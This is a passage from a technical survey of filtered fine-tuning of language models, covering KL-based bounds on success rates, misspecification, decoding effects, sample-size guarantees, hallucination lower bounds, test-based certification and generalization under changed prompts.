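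Qin and Springenberg's language-model experiment does not meet the conditions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions, selected for quality and diversity from a pool of 59,000. They say the solutions came from Google's Gemini Flash. They could not compute that model's probabilities, so they used the model they were about to train as a stand-in for π₀. Training can work well in this case, but c · exp(δ) gives no guarantee about the result.

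### Weighting the successes

Qin and Springenberg use their analysis to improve the method. Since the bound loosens as π̂ moves away from π₀, they introduce a second distribution, q, that moves along with the model, and weight each success by q(τ) / P₀(τ). The bound becomes

J ≥ E over π₀ of [ ( q(τ) / P₀(τ) ) · ( 1 + log( P̂(τ) / q(τ) ) ) · R(τ) ],

which equals J when q matches P̂. In practice q is a slightly older copy of the model being trained.

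Their example, which resembles the two servers, is a machine with two arms. The left arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right arm gives it every time, and the starting policy pulls them equally often. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning learns to pull the right arm two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With the weights, as the policy becomes more likely to pull the right arm, that arm's examples get more weight in the next step, until the policy pulls it every time. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the weighted version of their language model scored 66.7% and ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,000 solutions scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems.

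The weights are hard to control on long answers. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out, a sequence's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps. If the new model makes each token 1% more probable, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such answers can dominate training. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the ratios. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, applies the ratio token by token and clips it to between 0.2 and 1.8.

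The feedback that helps with the two arms can also do harm. Zhu and colleagues analyze a related method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights examples by the probability the model currently gives them. Probable examples get more weight and become even more probable, so the model concentrates on a shrinking part of its data. After training on 10,000 medical questions this way, the language model LLaMA-2-7B averaged 29.2% on three medical tests, down from 31.4% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average to 33.4%. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the weighted method's score to 42.0%. The training data were ordinary demonstrations rather than a model's own filtered attempts, but the feedback works the same way in both.

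Weighting also doesn't give developers a better floor they can measure. When q matches P̂, the bound is the importance-sampling formula for J, so estimating it means averaging the same unstable ratios. The average of their logarithms, δ, is much steadier.

### When the model cannot represent the target

More training reduces the KL divergence only if some setting of the model's parameters would fit better. Suppose half the prompts ask whether 91 is prime and half ask whether 97 is. The starting policy guesses, so it is right half the time. Every kept example says no to 91, which is 7 × 13, and yes to 97. Now suppose the model being trained can't tell the two numbers apart. It has to say yes to both with the same probability, p, and its success rate is

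0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.5,

whatever p is. Unlimited data and a flawless filter make no difference. The best available fit is p = 0.5, which leaves a KL divergence of ln 2, and the exponential floor is also 0.5.

Whether this model violates claim (c) depends on where the examples came from. If they came from a guessing policy, the model is no worse than that policy. If they came from a larger model that was right 90% of the time, the trained model scores 0.5, below the larger model's 0.9. Any model that starts as π₀ can stay at π₀, where δ is zero. With unlimited data, the parameters that maximize the likelihood of successes therefore have δ of at least zero, so c is still a floor however limited such a model is.

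Statisticians call this misspecification: no available setting of the parameters matches the distribution behind the data. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how it affects maximum likelihood. They first consider the case where some setting does match. In that case, for any reward between 0 and 1, the learned model's expected reward is at least the target's minus a distance between the two distributions over whole sequences. The bound on that distance shrinks as the number of examples grows and does not depend on the length of the sequences. So an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token on short answers need not persist on long ones, and the floor falls exponentially with length only if the loss per token stays the same.

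Under misspecification, length can matter a great deal, and maximum likelihood can choose the worse of two models even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a construction that looks as follows with illustrative numbers. Every correct answer is 100 tokens long. One prompt in 10 is of type X, one in 1,000 is of type Y, and the rest are easy. The developer can choose between two models:

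- Model A is perfect except on type Y, where it gives each required token a probability of only 0.37. It almost never completes a correct answer there, so it fails on 0.1% of all prompts.
- Model B is perfect except on type X, where its first token is wrong 20% of the time. It fails on 2% of all prompts.

Model A is clearly better, since Model B fails 20 times as often, but Model A has the higher log-loss. On type Y prompts, Model A loses about 1 nat per required token, which comes to 100 nats per answer and 0.1 nats averaged over all prompts. Model B loses ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, on each type X prompt, which averages to 0.022 nats over all prompts. Maximum likelihood therefore selects Model B.

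The exponential floor is correct for both models but ranks them in the wrong order, giving 0.90 for Model A and 0.98 for Model B. Log-loss keeps growing as a model becomes more confidently wrong, whereas a failed attempt loses the same reward however improbable the right answer was. Longer answers make this worse because the log-loss on a hopeless prompt grows with every token. If the probability a model gives a required token can be arbitrarily small, the model with the lower log-loss can fail a substantial fraction of the time while the other almost never fails.

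Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond the log-loss. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can, in the worst case, select a model whose error, measured by squared Hellinger distance, exceeds the best available model's by a factor proportional to the sequence length. In their example the best model's error is extremely small, so the result is weak evidence of how bad typical cases are. Comparing the probabilities of whole sequences under pairs of models avoids the growth with length, but it requires an optimization that is impractical for large models. They note that misspecification may arise, for example, when a weaker student is trained on a powerful teacher's output.

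### Greedy decoding

These floors all assume that the deployed system samples tokens with the probabilities π̂ gives them. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number below 15" and every answer is a single token. The trained model gives each of the six correct answers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) a probability of 0.1 and the wrong answer 9 a probability of 0.4. If π₊ chooses equally among the six, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.6) and the exponential floor is 0.6, which equals the success rate under sampling. Greedy decoding always outputs 9, so its success rate is zero.

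Greedy decoding can fail even when the model fits the training data closely. If the prompt asks for one of the first 100 primes, a model could give each of them a probability of 0.0098 and a single wrong number 0.02. The KL divergence is then only 0.02 and sampling succeeds 98% of the time, but greedy decoding always fails. A wrong answer needs less probability to be the most likely one when the correct answers are closer to equally likely.

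Greedy decoding can also raise the success rate. If one correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, greedy decoding always picks the correct one, so the success rate rises from 0.4 to 1. Lowering the sampling temperature makes probable tokens more probable, so it too can raise or lower the success rate. A developer can still use the floor c · exp(δ) by computing δ from the altered probabilities. But if the decoding rule gives zero probability to any success that π₀ could produce, δ is minus infinity and the floor is zero. Greedy decoding rules out some of these successes whenever π₀'s successes vary.

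## Finite data: memorized successes, unseen cases and what a test can certify

A developer trains on a finite sample from P₊, which a model can fit perfectly without learning anything more general. Suppose the training file holds correct answers to 1,000 arithmetic prompts and the model has more than enough parameters. The training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs in the file for that prompt and gives every other answer a probability of almost zero. The model then almost never fails on those 1,000 prompts, which is as close to the support restriction as a softmax allows. It could write anything on other prompts without affecting the loss.

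To be useful on new prompts, a model has to assign probability to answers that aren't in the fine-tuning data. Some of those answers are wrong, and the data alone doesn't determine which ones. Copying the successes therefore prevents failure only on the prompts in that data, and generalizing to new prompts brings back some chance of failure.

The simplest way to leave room for unseen actions is to add one to every action's count. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes a rule of this kind, which gives an action the probability (count + 1) / (total + A), where A is the number of available actions. If the demonstrator faced a junction with four exits nine times and always turned left, the rule gives left a probability of 10/13, or 0.77, and each other exit 1/13. At a junction the demonstrator never reached, every exit gets 1/4. The KL divergence from the demonstrator to this policy shrinks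 in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but it grows with the number of situations. For a language model, the situations are all possible texts, which are too many for a table of counts. The model's performance on new texts therefore depends on how far it carries over what it learned from other texts.

### How much the sample missed

The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be something not yet in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the fraction of draws whose value appears exactly once in the sample. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

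Suppose a help desk records 20 requests. Nine ask for a password reset, five for an address change and three for a refund, and the other three are each the only request of their kind. The estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 15%. If one request is removed from the record, its kind will be missing from the other 19 only if it was one of those three singletons, which is true of 3 of the 20 possible removals.

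If a model has memorized a correct reply to every kind of request in the record, its success rate is at least one minus the missing mass, or about 85% here. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 requests, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Memorization alone therefore provides a reward floor, but the floor disappears when prompts rarely repeat. If a developer collects 1,000 mathematics problems and no two are the same, the estimated missing mass is 100%, and a model that only memorizes has no floor.

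The sample size has to be the number of prompts drawn as users send them, so forty kept answers to one problem count as a single draw.

### A guarantee for new prompts

To say anything about new prompts, a theorem has to limit what the model could do there. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give such a theorem, building on the work of Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Let Π be the set of policies that training could select, and let |Π| be their number, which is finite. Suppose that the demonstrator (the policy that produced the examples, here π₊) is one of them, and that it is always correct. Then after training by maximum likelihood on m independent examples, the model's failure rate is at most

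6 · log(2|Π|/δ) / m,

with probability at least 1 − δ. In this section δ is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail, and has nothing to do with the likelihood gain.

The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q:

D² = Σ ( √P(τ) − √Q(τ) )².

If the demonstrator P never fails, then √P(τ) is zero for every failed trajectory τ, so each one adds Q(τ) to the sum. The failure rate of the policy Q is therefore at most D², which means a policy can fail often only if it is far from the demonstrator.

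A distant policy is also unlikely to win on likelihood. The chance that Q gives m examples from P at least as high a likelihood as P itself does is no more than (1 − D²/2)^m, which is below exp(−mD²/2). With |Π| rivals, the chance that any policy at distance D or more wins is at most |Π| · exp(−mD²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

D² = 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / m,

which is the form in which Foster and colleagues state it. Joshi and colleagues use a looser constant.

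The guarantee is strong for a small set of policies: with 1,000 policies, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the failure rate is at most 6.4%. But a model with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, and six times that is 133 million. With fewer than 133 million examples, the bound on the failure rate is above 100% and therefore vacuous. Guaranteeing 90% success requires 1.3 billion examples. The 40,820 trajectories used to train *Marathoner*'s 9-billion-parameter model would support a 90% guarantee only for a model with about 30 parameters.

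Joshi and colleagues call this parameter counting "crude". It treats every parameter setting as equally available, although fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually stays near it. They don't quantify how much difference that starting point makes, so the theorem shows why more data helps but doesn't give a usable number for a real model.

The assumption that π₊ belongs to Π is also strong. A model that starts as π₀ can represent π₀, but it may have no parameter setting that represents π₊.

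If the demonstrator sometimes fails, as π₊ does when luck plays a part, the theorem limits how far the model can fall below the demonstrator. This limit is the square root of the earlier expression, so a maximum loss of 1% with an always-correct demonstrator becomes a maximum of 10 percentage points with a fallible one.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

The bound contains no term for task length. This is surprising because Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when an imitator makes an error with small probability ε at each step, the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps, H. One wrong action can take the agent into a situation the demonstrator never visited. With no examples to follow there, it may keep making errors until the task ends.

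Suppose an agent earns one point per step for 100 steps, errs with probability 0.001 at each step, and earns nothing after its first error. It loses about 5 points on average. Over 200 steps it loses about 19, nearly four times as many, because it has twice as many chances to go wrong and twice as many points to lose.

Foster and colleagues show that training with the log-loss removes one of these two factors of H under certain conditions. They track the probability that the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator during a task, whereas the older analysis tracked the average error per step. Until the first departure, both have taken the same actions and so face the same situations. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation, the probability of a departure is therefore the same on the demonstrator's trajectories as on the imitator's. The training data, which contain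 only the demonstrator's trajectories, are then enough to control it. A departure can lower the total reward by at most R, the largest total reward available.

The resulting bound on the lost reward is

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of trajectories. With pass/fail rewards R is 1, so length drops out completely. With one point per step R equals H, so the loss grows in proportion to length and no longer with its square. Ross and Bagnell's calculation is still correct for an agent with a fixed error rate per step. What changed is that a per-step error rate is no longer the quantity that training has to control.

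Foster and colleagues tested this by training an imitator on an expert agent's trajectories and varying the length of the task. On a simulated walking robot, the imitator's shortfall did not depend on length. On the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank slightly as the task got longer. In simpler experiments with transformers generating text, performance mostly did not depend on length, though the pattern was less clear.

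Besides unlimited optimization, the result requires that the demonstrator be in Π and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step had its own parameters, log |Π| would grow with H and the missing factor would return. If the demonstrator is not in Π, length can also matter, as it did for Models A and B.

One remedy for compounding errors is to let the imitator act and have the demonstrator label the correct action in each situation the imitator reaches. Foster and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, even this extra labeling does no better than log-loss imitation for some sets of policies. They add that it may still help in practice, where the conditions often fail.

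Demonstrators that vary their behavior are harder to imitate. In general the loss then shrinks only as 1/√n, and its size depends on how much the demonstrator's chance of success varies with its choices. π₊ varies its behavior, since it may use either method of multiplying. But when actions alone decide the outcome, every choice it makes leads to success, so this variation is zero and the faster rate applies, up to a logarithmic factor. In the two-server example, the choice determines whether the chance of success is 80% or 20%, so the slower rate remains.

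### When correct examples are not enough

All these guarantees assume that the developer's set of policies is small and includes the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the developer knows only that the true marking scheme is on a short list. This seems more natural, because describing what makes a proof correct is easier than describing how a particular student writes proofs. They show that maximum likelihood can then fail almost completely, even when every example is correct and the list has only two marking schemes.

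In the first construction, every prompt has two possible answers, 0 and 1. The strict scheme accepts only 0, and the lenient scheme accepts both. The strict scheme is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. The developer fits a policy by maximum likelihood, choosing among all policies that are always correct under at least one scheme.

Such a policy must answer 0 on every prompt in the file. On a new prompt it may answer 1, because the lenient scheme allows that and no example in the file rules it out. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally common prompts, a policy that answers 0 on the prompts it has seen and 1 on all others has the highest possible likelihood but succeeds on at most 1% of prompts.

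The policy that answers 0 everywhere has exactly the same likelihood. The construction therefore proves that maximizing likelihood does not favor a perfect policy over a nearly useless one, and that any success on new prompts has to come from how the model tends to generalize. It does not predict how real networks behave, because a neural network trained only on zeros would probably learn to answer 0 everywhere.

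Their second construction rules that out by allowing only one policy per scheme, which picks at random from the answers the scheme accepts. For a single prompt, scheme 1 accepts 100 answers and scheme 2 accepts 101, and the only answer they share is y*. Scheme 2 is correct, and the demonstrator always gives y*. The likelihood of m demonstrations is (1/100)^m under the policy for scheme 1 and (1/101)^m under the policy for scheme 2. Maximum likelihood therefore selects scheme 1, and each additional demonstration increases the likelihood ratio in its favor. The selected policy is right only when it picks y*, which is 1% of the time.

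This is an extreme case of misspecification, since neither policy can simply repeat y*. The exponential floor holds throughout. The KL divergence from the demonstrator is ln 100, so the floor is 0.01, equal to the actual success rate.

Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that succeeds in both cases. It keeps a weight for each marking scheme, starting at 1, and goes through the examples one at a time:

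1. On each prompt, it picks the answer that has the greatest total weight of schemes accepting it.
2. It then looks at the demonstration and deletes every scheme that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration, so the learner deletes at least as much weight as it adds. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the weight of the true scheme doubles. That weight starts at 1 and can never exceed the number of schemes, so it can double at most log₂(number of schemes) times. With a million schemes, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though no one tells it when it has made one. A plain majority vote, without the doubling, can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of schemes.

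In the first construction, both schemes accept 0 and only one accepts 1, so the learner answers 0 from the start. In the second, y* is the only answer with two votes. The learner never tries to match how often the demonstrator gives each answer. Matching those frequencies can be impossible even when success is trivial. For example, if every answer to every question were acceptable, the learner would always succeed, but no amount of data on old questions would reveal which answers the demonstrator prefers on new ones.

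The drawback is that a direct implementation stores a weight for every scheme, and if a neural network represents the scheme, the number of schemes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for future work.

Unlike this learner, a developer who does filtered fine-tuning has the filter. In the first construction, running the filter on a single sampled answer of 1 would rule out the lenient scheme. The discarded failures contain that information, but maximum likelihood on the successes doesn't use it.

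#### Returning more than one answer

The number of examples needed also depends on how many answers the system may return. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a system that returns k answers to each prompt and is scored on the best one. It makes no assumption about how good the demonstrator is. To come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate, a system that returns one answer can need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². With two or more answers, the number is proportional to 1/ε.

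In their example, only one of two possible answers, a and b, is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer slightly more than half the time, with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A system that returns one answer has to work out which is more common, and detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. A system that returns two answers needs no examples because it can give both.

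Increasing k further also reduces the number of examples needed, in proportion to 1/log k, but this reduction can disappear if one policy has to do well under every marking scheme at once. The change from 1/ε² to 1/ε matters mainly for data with lucky successes or marking errors, since a single answer already achieves the faster rate when the demonstrator is always correct. Producing k answers helps only if someone can pick out the good one.

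### Errors after error-free training

The results so far give upper limits on failure. Research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods, gives lower limits that hold even when the training text contains no errors.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. It assumes that the model is calibrated. Roughly, this means that if statements are grouped by the probability the model gives them, each group's total probability matches how often its statements occur in real text. A calibrated model has to reserve about as much probability for unseen facts as they actually have, which is called the missing mass. But it can't distinguish unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods, so nearly all the reserved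 probability goes to them.

The hallucination rate is then at least the Good–Turing estimate, minus some correction terms. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model makes up about half of the lunches it describes. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result directly in terms of the missing mass, which approximately equals the hallucination rate under calibration and some regularity assumptions.

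*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels an answer valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If nobody can learn to separate valid answers from invalid ones, this classifier must make many mistakes, and the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

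For arbitrary facts with N training examples, the error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

with 99% probability. The singleton rate is the fraction of the N examples whose prompt is answered exactly once in the data, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. Suppose that 20% of examples are singletons and calibration is perfect. With 100 million examples, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million, the correction for sample size is much larger and the lower limit falls to about 8%.

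A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound, as does one that only repeats its training text, but neither is calibrated. Ordinary training pushes a model toward calibration because a miscalibrated model could reduce its log-loss by rescaling its probabilities. Accounts of the work differ on whether hallucination is inevitable because they consider different models. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, Vempala says that it is, because models are calibrated to limited data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls inevitability a misconception, because models can abstain. Both are right, since a calibrated model of arbitrary facts can't avoid errors but a system that is allowed to give up calibration can.

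#### What carries over to fine-tuning

The same mechanism applies to fine-tuning on filtered successes. The training data contain no errors if the filter is accurate, and maximum likelihood pushes the model toward calibration, as in pretraining. Training on error-free examples therefore doesn't produce an error-free model when the answers follow no rule.

The numbers apply less well to filtered fine-tuning, for three reasons. First, the lower limit applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic problems such as arithmetic, which make up much of the data in filtered fine-tuning. Second, the theorem assumes that the model learns everything from the N examples, but a fine-tuned model already knows many facts from pretraining. Third, the correction for sample size is about 0.9 for a file of 10,000 examples, so the bound is almost uninformative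 even if no prompt repeats. Duplicating each example would reduce the singleton rate to zero without teaching the model anything, but the theorem would no longer apply because it requires independent samples.

Filtering can also remove abstentions, the safest way to avoid errors. Under pass/fail grading, as Kalai and colleagues point out, "I don't know" never scores better than a guess, and a filter based on an answer key discards it. Suppose π₀ hasn't learned certain people's birthdays. It abstains 90% of the time and guesses a date at random the other 10%. The filter keeps only the correct guesses, so the training file contains dates and no abstentions. Suppose the trained model then always guesses when asked about other people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. Its success rate rises from 0.03% to 0.27%, an improvement by the filter's measure, but the share of questions it answers falsely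 rises from 10% to almost 100%.

### What a test can certify

A developer can estimate an upper limit on a particular model's failure rate by testing it. Suppose the trained model attempts 300 new prompts, chosen at random from those it will face in use, and succeeds on all of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n successes in n attempts, the limit is about 3/n, so the developer would need about 3,000 prompts to show a failure rate below 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

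Certifying 90% success by testing takes 29 new prompts without a failure, while the training bound requires 1.3 billion training examples for the million-parameter model. The training bound has to cover every policy that training might have selected, so it depends on log |Π|. The test evaluates a single policy that the developer has already chosen, so the number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the model's size.

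That advantage shrinks if the developer uses the test to choose the model. Suppose 20 versions attempt the same 300 prompts and the developer releases one that made no mistakes. To keep 95% confidence, the calculation must allow for 20 chances of a lucky result, which raises the certified failure rate from 1% to 2%. The reasoning is the same as in the training bound, with |Π| = 20.

A test also certifies only the average failure rate across prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a type on which the model always fails, the 300-prompt test has a 74% chance of including none of that type. No finite number of successes can establish the support restriction, because a failure rate of one in a million would almost never show up in a test of this size. An agent that passes the test and then makes a million attempts could fail nearly 10,000 times without contradicting the certificate.

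*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds the test for claim (c), the comparison with the starting policy, into the training procedure. Its algorithm sets aside some of the old policy's trajectories and uses the rest to propose a new policy. It then uses the set-aside trajectories to compute a lower confidence limit on the new policy's expected reward. It returns the new policy only if this limit exceeds a level the user has chosen, such as the old policy's performance. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

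The method doesn't have to run the new policy, which helps when a bad policy could injure a patient. But it relies on importance sampling, and on long answers the weights become so large that the confidence limit is usually too low to approve a new policy. A developer who can safely run both models on new prompts and grade the results will get a much tighter comparison.

If the filter still works after release, the developer can also apply it to the model's output by sampling answers until one passes. Doing this with π₀ produces exactly the distribution P₊, without any training. At a success rate of 0.4, it takes 2.5 attempts on average, while a fine-tuned model that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.1. If the system stops after four failed attempts, π₀ returns no answer 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.01% of the time, assuming the success rate is the same on every prompt. With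 either model, every answer the user receives has passed the filter, so the support restriction holds for the system's output no matter how often the model fails.

This works for a program with unit tests or a proof that a computer can check. It doesn't work when the filter is an answer key, because no key exists for a question whose answer the user doesn't already know. The attempts also have to be harmless until the filter has approved one. Writing and testing code in an isolated copy of a project meets this condition, but sending emails doesn't, because the agent can't take them back.

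## New prompts and traits the filter does not check

A test on 300 prompts certifies a model only for the mix of prompts it sampled, and filtered fine-tuning changes that mix before training starts. If prompt x makes up a share p(x) of the prompts in use, and π₀ succeeds on it with probability c(x), its share of the kept data is

p(x) · c(x) / c,

where c is the average success rate over all prompts. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the shares are 90% and 10%.

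The same thing happens when developers reuse stored successes during reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that successes accumulate fastest on prompts with high pass rates, so the stored data overrepresents what the model already does reliably. One remedy is to replay prompts with low recorded pass rates more often. But a prompt's recorded pass rate changes only when the prompt is freshly sampled again, so training can keep replaying a prompt the model has since learned.

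### A model that cannot fit every prompt

The mix matters once a model can't fit every prompt exactly, because maximum likelihood then favors the prompts that have the most examples. Suppose training can reach only two settings of the parameters, a specialist and a generalist, and both keep the correct answers to each prompt in π₀'s proportions:

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy prompt | 0.99 | 0.90 |
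| Success on the hard prompt | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average success in use | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Excess loss on the kept data (90/10) | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Excess loss on balanced data (50/50) | 0.352 | 0.105 |

The specialist has the lower loss on the kept data, so training selects it, even though it fails two and a half times as often in use. Its exponential floor is exp(−0.078), or 0.92. This floor holds for the 90/10 mix, where the specialist succeeds 94% of the time, but not for the prompts in use.

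If the developer keeps the same number of randomly chosen successes for each prompt, training selects the generalist. Balancing also changes the guarantee. With natural proportions the floor is c · exp(δ), where δ is the likelihood gain. With balanced data, the same argument applied to each prompt and then averaged gives

J ≥ g · exp(δ_b),

where δ_b is the likelihood gain with every prompt in use counted equally and g is the geometric mean of the starting success rates. For the two prompts, g is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, while c is 0.5.

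For the generalist, the balanced floor is 0.90, exactly its true success rate, while the natural floor is 0.62. However, a δ_b of zero no longer means that the model is as good as π₀. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on both prompts has a δ_b of zero because it is three times worse than π₀ on one and three times better on the other, but its average success rate is 0.3, down from 0.5 for π₀. A developer can get both benefits by training on balanced data and then measuring δ on held-out successes in their natural proportions.

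Balancing takes more attempts, since collecting k successes on a prompt requires k / c(x) attempts on average. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, sampled up to 128 answers to each mathematics question and kept one correct answer if there was any. With this method, a question with a 1% success rate has a 72% chance of being included. The extra attempts may not be worthwhile. When they kept only the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model did about as well on mathematics and better on other reasoning tasks. They suggest that training on questions that are too hard for the model can harm generalization.

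### How far a guarantee carries over

Suppose a trained model fails on 2% of attempts in one mix of prompts, and a new mix makes no prompt more than B times as common. The overall failure rate is the sum of each prompt's share of the mix times its failure rate. No term in that sum grows more than B-fold, so the total can't either. With B = 10, the failure rate on the new mix is at most 20%.

The model reaches that limit if all its failures are on prompts that become ten times as common. At B = 50 the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. The bound also covers the change in prompt mix that filtering causes. For the shift from the kept data back to the prompts in use, B is c divided by the lowest success rate, or 5 in the example. The specialist fails 5.9% of the time on the kept mix and 25.5% in use, within the limit of 29.5%.

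For prompts that never occurred in the old mix, B is infinite, so the theorems guarantee nothing. If these prompts make up 5% of the new mix, the developer has to add 5 percentage points to the limit on the failure rate, as though the model failed on all of them. How often it actually fails on them depends on how training generalizes, which the theorems don't determine.

### Changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this by changing the rules of a task after training. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) In one task, a model has to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The training prompt includes the rule that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. A model that reads the rule and a model that always uses 10 fit the training data equally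 well, so likelihood doesn't distinguish them.

In the second task, the model navigates real streets. It learns to give compass directions and then has to use "left" and "right" instead. Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of both tasks, replacing black suits with red ones and New York with other cities. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by each method with equal computation, starting from the same checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning.

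| What changed | Before (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, streets as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Color of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

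The fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, measured per step, is what we would expect if the model kept giving compass directions. It also violates claim (c) by a wide margin on the new prompts.

The experiment is a weaker test of filtered fine-tuning than the paper's title suggests, because the model trained with reinforcement learning also had the advantage of trying again after a verifier commented on each answer. On the text version of the card game, ten rounds of this raised performance under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points, while a single round raised it by 0.48.

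Later work mostly attributes the poor results to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces them to fixed instruction templates, because the model can ignore the wording of the rules if it never varies. Varying the prompts and including worked reasoning in the answers made supervised fine-tuning match or beat reinforcement learning on that paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that other comparisons varied a good deal in their conditions.

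Hou and colleagues found that the comparisons had also given the two methods unequal amounts of data. In their setup, reinforcement learning generated eight answers per question, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, such as science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per question scored lower. It came close with about 39,000 correct answers, as many per question as reinforcement learning had produced, and matched reinforcement learning when 98,000 wrong answers were added.

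Correctness therefore didn't limit generalization here. The wrong answers may have helped because they contain many correct steps, which a filter on the final answer throws away. Larger files also include more rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method in each answer and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Models trained on more answers per question used the rare methods more often on other tasks and solved more questions with them.

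The paper also proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Each question has K correct answers, one common in the training data and the rest rare, and each new prompt calls for one particular answer. If that answer's share of the training data is at least 1/log K, the fine-tuned model almost always gives it. If the share is 1/K or less, the success rate is at most one half, even though every training example was correct. The proof covers a single training step in a very simple network, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict much about real models.

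Averages can also hide a drop below the starting model. One of Hou and colleagues' models, trained on one correct answer per question from the larger Qwen3-14B, rose from 23.3 to 45.3 on a planning test but fell from 9.2 to 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Scores that low probably mean the grader couldn't find an answer in the expected format, which is still a failure for a user who depends on that format.

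Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute the problem to the loss. They rewrite the gradient of supervised fine-tuning as a reinforcement-learning gradient in which each example is weighted by one over its current probability. The least likely examples therefore dominate, and the model overfits them. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on an ordinary mathematics test but fell from 15.9% to 12.6% on olympiad problems. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, discussed earlier, cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability, and it raised the olympiad score to 27.1%. But the same change lowered scores in Zhu and colleagues' medical experiment.

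### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task can also make it worse at other tasks it could already do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. When both methods improved performance on the new task equally, supervised fine-tuning reduced performance on unrelated tests much more than reinforcement learning did.

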